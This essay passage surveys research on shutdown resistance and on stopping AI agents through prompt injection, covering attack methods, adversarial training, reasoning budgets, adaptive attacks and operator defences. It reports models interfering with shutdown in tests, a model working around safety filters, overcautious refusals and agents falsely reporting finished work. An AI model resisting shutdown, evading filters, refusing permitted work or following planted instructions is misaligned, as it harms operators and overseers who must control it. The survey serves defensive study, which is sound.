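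Under the third theorem, an agent that will sometimes give up a little now for more later will also, in some cases, give up something now to prevent or cause a later press of the shutdown button. The more patient the agent is, the more it will sacrifice. Patience makes an agent useful for long projects, so Thornley sees a trade-off between usefulness and ease of shutdown.

Thornley considers training agents to dislike tampering, but doubts that anyone could be confident the dislike was strong and general enough. A more promising idea is to drop the requirement that the agent can compare every pair of outcomes. The agent would then have preferences only between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time.

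*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes how Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents of this kind in small gridworlds. The agents learned to choose almost at random between shorter and longer runs, while collecting nearly as many coins as possible in whichever they chose. Thorstad objects that this sacrifices too much. In one example, pressing a button extends a run from two steps to five, which lets the agent collect both coins instead of one. An ordinary agent would press the button every time, but an agent with no preference about run length presses it only half the time.

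### Whether trained models are agents of this kind

Thorstad also doubts these arguments show that a dangerous agent would refuse to shut down. Omohundro's argument shows that staying on helps with many individual goals. But an agent may have several goals at once, and some of them, such as respecting people's wishes, can outweigh its reason to keep running.

A request can also change what an agent prefers. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Likewise, an agent might prefer to keep working, but prefer to stop once someone asks it to. The request is evidence that continuing could be harmful, especially if the person explains why.

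Another argument, from Krakovna and Kramar (2023), assumes that training is equally likely to produce any set of rewards that fits the situations the agent has already met. On that assumption, an agent in a new situation will probably resist shutdown, because many more of the possible rewards favour continuing than favour shutting down. Thorstad replies that someone who has learned not to steal doesn't need special training to avoid stealing an unattended albino snake. Language models also apply what they have learned to new cases, though imperfectly. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related objection to an argument from Turner and colleagues: we can't infer much about how an agent with particular values will behave from how it would behave under most possible values.

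Some language models have interfered with shutdown in tests, but Thorstad considers this evidence too limited to predict what a model would do when a catastrophe was at stake.

These are good objections to the claim that trained models will generally resist their owners. They are much less reassuring for an outsider who wants to stop an agent, because an agent that respects its owner's wishes has a reason to ignore a stranger who tells it to abandon the owner's work. The stranger's message would have to pass for the owner's or persuade the agent that the work is harmful. In KILLBENCH, the handwritten instruction relied on disguise, while AutoGuard's text relied mostly on persuasion.

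## Whether training, scale and filtering make agents harder to stop

An agent may have good reason to ignore a stranger's order to stop, but first it has to notice that the order came from a stranger. The model might notice this unaided, especially if it is large or has time to reason. Its developer can train it on hostile text or add a filter that checks what it reads. The operator, who runs the agent for a particular job, can remove text before the agent sees it, restart the agent, or switch to another model.

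### One channel for every instruction

A language model receives its developer's rules, its user's request and the web page it is reading as one sequence of text. Special markers show where each part begins, but a page can imitate the markers or claim to come from the developer. An order to stop on a web page reaches the model in the same way as an order to email invoices to a stranger, so a model that learns to disregard orders in web pages will tend to disregard both.

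A defence that stops the agent whenever it finds suspicious text makes the agent harder to hijack but easier to stop. Suppose a filter ends the invoice job when it detects a planted instruction. An attacker can no longer steal the invoices with a crude instruction, but can use one to end the job. If the filter instead deletes the instruction and lets the job continue, the attacker can do neither.

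A filter that ends the job when it flags a page can stop an agent even when there is no attacker. If it wrongly flags one harmless page in 200, a job that involves reading 200 harmless pages has about a 63% chance of ending by mistake. If the filter deleted flagged pages instead, the agent would lose one page on average.

### Whether larger models resist better

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested whether size alone makes language models harder to attack in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They attacked two families of models that come in many sizes. One family, Pythia, ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. They turned most of the models into classifiers that answer questions such as whether an email is spam. Each attack added a short string to the input, and succeeded if it made a model change a correct answer to a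 wrong one. The main attack used the model's weights to find promising changes to a string of ten tokens, kept the best change and repeated the process.

Larger models resisted the attack better on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. When the task was to judge whether one word was longer than another, size made no apparent difference. These classifiers had no safety training and are much simpler than an agent, so the results apply most directly to the filters around agents, which are often classifiers too.

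*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a public contest with more capable models. For a month in spring 2025, almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models in 44 scenarios. They saw the result of each attempt and could adapt the next. Of about 1.8 million attempts, over 62,000 succeeded, for example by getting an agent to leak private data or take a forbidden action. Every model failed repeatedly. Attacks hidden in material the agent read succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed into the chat.

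More capable models were slightly more robust on average, but the link was weak. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o but not proportionally harder to attack. The models o3-mini and o4-mini had similar abilities but differed a lot in robustness.

### Training on attacks

In adversarial training, a developer attacks a model, trains it to respond correctly to those attacks, and repeats. In each round, Howe and colleagues added 200 new attacks on the current model to a pool, then trained the model on a mix of 1,000 pooled attacks and ordinary examples. After five rounds, the attack success rate on several tasks had fallen from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Accuracy on ordinary examples usually held steady or improved. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more total compute.

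An attacker can respond by spending more as well. Howe and colleagues measured how much compute an attacker needed to maintain a 2% success rate against the spam classifiers as the defender trained for longer. The relationship was roughly

A ∝ Dˢ, with s below 1

where A is the attacker's compute and D is the defender's. If s were 0.5, a defender who spent four times as much would force the attacker to spend only twice as much. Attackers had this kind of advantage at every model size tested. But it shrank as the models grew, so defenders might eventually come out ahead if the trend continues.

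Training also protects best against attacks like those it included. These classifiers had trained on strings placed at the end of the input, but someone who writes a web page can put the text anywhere on it. The large models kept most of their resistance when the attacker moved the string to 90% of the way through the input, but no model reliably resisted a string at the start.

### Longer reasoning

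Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and an operator can often let them reason for longer without retraining them. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether longer reasoning made OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini harder to attack. In one test, the models had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage, which the attacker filled with text meant to change the answer. In another, they answered a question using a web page that contained planted instructions to output a certain word. In most of the tests, attack success fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer, although the researchers hadn't trained them against the attacks.

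Human attackers also needed more attempts when o1-preview did more reasoning. Forty testers tried to get forbidden answers from the model without knowing how much reasoning it was doing. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts at the lowest of five reasoning settings and 22.6 at the highest. The three settings in between hardly differed, with averages of 15.6 to 16.8.

Extra reasoning helped little when the rules were open to interpretation. However long the model reasoned, an automated attacker could usually rephrase a request for harmful information until answering it no longer clearly broke the rules. Many stop signals are similarly ambiguous. A careful model may work out that developers don't post orders to it on shopping sites, but if a page argues that the agent's task is illegal, more reasoning may lead the agent to agree, sometimes correctly.

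Attackers can also exploit a model's reasoning by making it waste time. Zaremba and colleagues found that models sometimes got caught in long, unproductive loops of thought, which they call "nerd sniping". At all but the lowest reasoning setting, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical ones. One automated attacker managed to distract a model with unrelated work. An input that reliably did this would stop an agent, and a larger reasoning budget might only prolong the delay. The researchers also found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less and left it more vulnerable, though the prompt worked less well on o1-preview.

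Later work supports the main result but limits where it applies. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025), Wu, Xiang and colleagues found similar gains in smaller open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3. But when the intermediate steps were accessible, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning adds the most protection to models that are already fairly robust. In the 2025 contest, extra reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet marginally and o3-mini hardly at all.

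### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Researchers often test a new defence only against a fixed list of old attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences with methods chosen and tuned for each one. Typically, a program generated candidate texts, scored how close each came to working, and used the best to produce new ones. The team also ran a contest with more than 500 human attackers. In the original tests, most of the defences had attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks beat most of the 12 more than 90% of the time.

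Two of the defences only change the prompt. One marks which text the model should trust, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Old attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against them, but the new ones succeeded more than 95% of the time. A common trick was to present the attacker's action as a step the user's task required, so reminding the model of its task didn't help.

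Training on a fixed set of attacks did no better. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, attack success rose from 2% to 96%. Nasr and colleagues argue that only training that keeps generating attacks against the current model has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack it uses. Howe and colleagues trained their classifiers this way, and other researchers did the same with KataGo, but nine rounds of attack and defence protected it only partly.

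The new attacks also evaded three of the four detectors more than 90% of the time, and the fourth 71% of the time. The successful texts often read like ordinary office instructions, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of harmless text. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers. However, detectors of this kind usually replace a flagged answer with a standard refusal, which is what someone trying to halt the agent wants.

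These attackers had plenty of computing power and could see from the detectors' confidence scores how close each attempt had come. A stranger trying to stop an unfamiliar agent would rarely have either advantage. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a ten-day contest in which about 98% of the 217 active players completed the introductory challenge, but only about 34% solved the last one. The organisers attribute the drop to defences with several steps, though some players may have run out of time.

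### Injection rates in 2026

Attack success now varies widely with the model, the setting and the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a test by the security firm Gray Swan, and VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* covers two later models, and Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency's blog, quotes Anthropic's rate for Fable 5. The Gemini figure comes from Kurakin and colleagues' experiment with teams of attacking agents.

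| Model and setting | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer, no safeguards | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, later Gray Swan test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, later Gray Swan test | 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Fable 5, coding, attackers adapted | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
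| Gemini 4 Argon, outer defences off, attackers adapted | 320 per scenario | 34% |

The tests differ too much to compare all the rows directly. For example, Opus 4.6 failed often when operating a computer but resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. It also matters whether a rate is measured per attempt. If Fable 5's 0.41% is, and the attempts are independent, an attacker with 200 attempts would have about a 56% chance of succeeding at least once.

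Repeated attempts can also succeed less often than that formula predicts. If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, a hundred attempts would almost always include at least one success, but they did so only 63% of the time. Some scenarios were probably much harder to break than others.

Opus 5's browser agent resisted the attacks in all 129 test scenarios, though its true failure rate in similar scenarios could still be about 2%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, calls the model the company's most robust yet on an external test of indirect injection. OpenAI's models have improved less evenly. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 rarely failed when attacks came through the chat, but failed more often when they came through tools and outside material.

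The attacks from the 2025 contest have also become much less effective. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that on the benchmark built from that contest, the success rate for one attempt was 0.1%, compared with about 18% for Opus 4.6. The rate for Mythos Preview stayed near zero even after 100 attempts. This shows strong resistance to known kinds of attack, but Nasr and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume the same resistance to new ones. The results also don't show that capability alone makes a model robust, because developers have presumably trained newer models specifically against injection.

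Resisting injection differs slightly from resisting a forged order. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it can't verify. A stop signal presented as coming from the operator is one such claim.

### When resisting means stopping

Injection tests usually measure whether the agent followed the instructions in the planted text, so an agent that abandons its task on seeing the text can pass. Reco, a security company, found that Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 earned almost the same safety scores, although Fable returned an empty response 61% of the time and Opus did so 1% of the time. Opus usually explained what it was refusing. Even on attacks meant to disrupt the agent's operation, Fable returned an empty response in 37% of cases.

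An empty response protects the invoices from a thief but may leave them unreconciled. Whether the agent has halted depends on what the operator's software does next. If the software treats an empty response as the end of the job, a vandal can stop the agent with text that Fable correctly rejects.

Greater caution can also affect harmless work. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 resisted injection better than Sonnet 4.6. On coding tasks related to cybersecurity, it refused malicious requests much more reliably but also turned down more harmless ones. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) compares Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because its cybersecurity filters interfered with unrelated tasks.

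Developers can sometimes improve both sides of this trade-off. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones. A developer can also reduce refusals without weakening resistance to injection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did at least about as well as Opus 5 on every injection test, yet refused malicious requests less often than the other models tested. According to the card, it is also more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Context bombs and legal notices are unlikely to stop a model that rarely refuses.

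Suspicion is especially disruptive when agents work together, because a request from an agent that an attacker has taken over looks much like a legitimate one. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (2025), an AAAI conference paper, simulated groups of agents in which an attacker controlled one member and malicious instructions spread to the others. The researchers tried general safety instructions and "vaccines", which are false memories of having handled such messages safely. These defences reduced the spread but tended to make the agents worse at working together, and the safest agents were often less cooperative.

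Small amounts of excess caution add up in a group. If each of five agents in a chain wrongly turns down 5% of legitimate requests, only about 77% of jobs get through all five. An attacker might be able to slow such a group just by making its agents treat each other's requests as suspicious.

### What the operator can add

An operator who knows what information an agent needs can sometimes block an attack without recognising it. If the invoice agent needs only dates, amounts and account numbers, an ordinary program can extract those fields and discard everything else, so a paragraph of orders or alarming text never reaches the model. This doesn't work for an agent that has to read and understand whole web pages, and it doesn't catch a false number in the right field.

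Restarting the agent helps if the input works only some of the time. On average, AutoGuard's text halted about 47% of the runs it reached. If every run had that chance independently, three runs in a row would all halt only about 10% of the time. Restarting doesn't help against an input that triggers a fixed rule, such as the test string that stopped the Wikipedia agent, so the operator has to remove the text instead.

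Switching models can keep an agent running when an attacker triggers a refusal or a backdoor, but the replacement may be easier to hijack. Developers can choose whether another model takes over flagged requests to Fable 5, according to The Decoder. paddo points out that in Anthropic's attack tests on Fable 5.1, every successful attack ran on the fallback model.

Which defender can help depends on how the input works:

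| Stopping input | The model | Its developer | The operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged order to stop | Can ignore it if it doubts the sender | Can train the model to distrust orders in outside text | Can delete it or warn the agent about it |
| Argument that the task is harmful | May agree with it | Can train better judgement | Can explain why the task is legitimate |
| Text that sets off a separate filter | Can't override the filter | Can make the filter more precise | Can delete the text, clear the history or swap models |
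| Endless work or a false trail | May notice that it is making no progress | Can train it to change course | Can set time limits and restart |
| Planted trigger | Probably won't know it is there | Can retrain the model, without certainty of removing the trigger | Can swap to an unrelated model |
| Situation the model misjudges | Sees no danger | Can train on known cases | Can swap to a model without the same flaw |

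Operators can counter almost every input in some way, but they usually need to notice that the agent has stopped and find out why. False trails are harder to notice than halts because the agent may report that it has finished. Developers already help operators with unwanted stops. For example, Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* has advice on agents that end their turn before the work is done and on caution that builds up.

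Someone running a malicious agent can use the same methods. An escaped agent has no operator to apply them, but if it is capable enough, it might apply some itself. Anthropic's monitoring found Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs monitored, apparently to complete its user's task. An agent that did this more often could also try to work around a filter that halted it.
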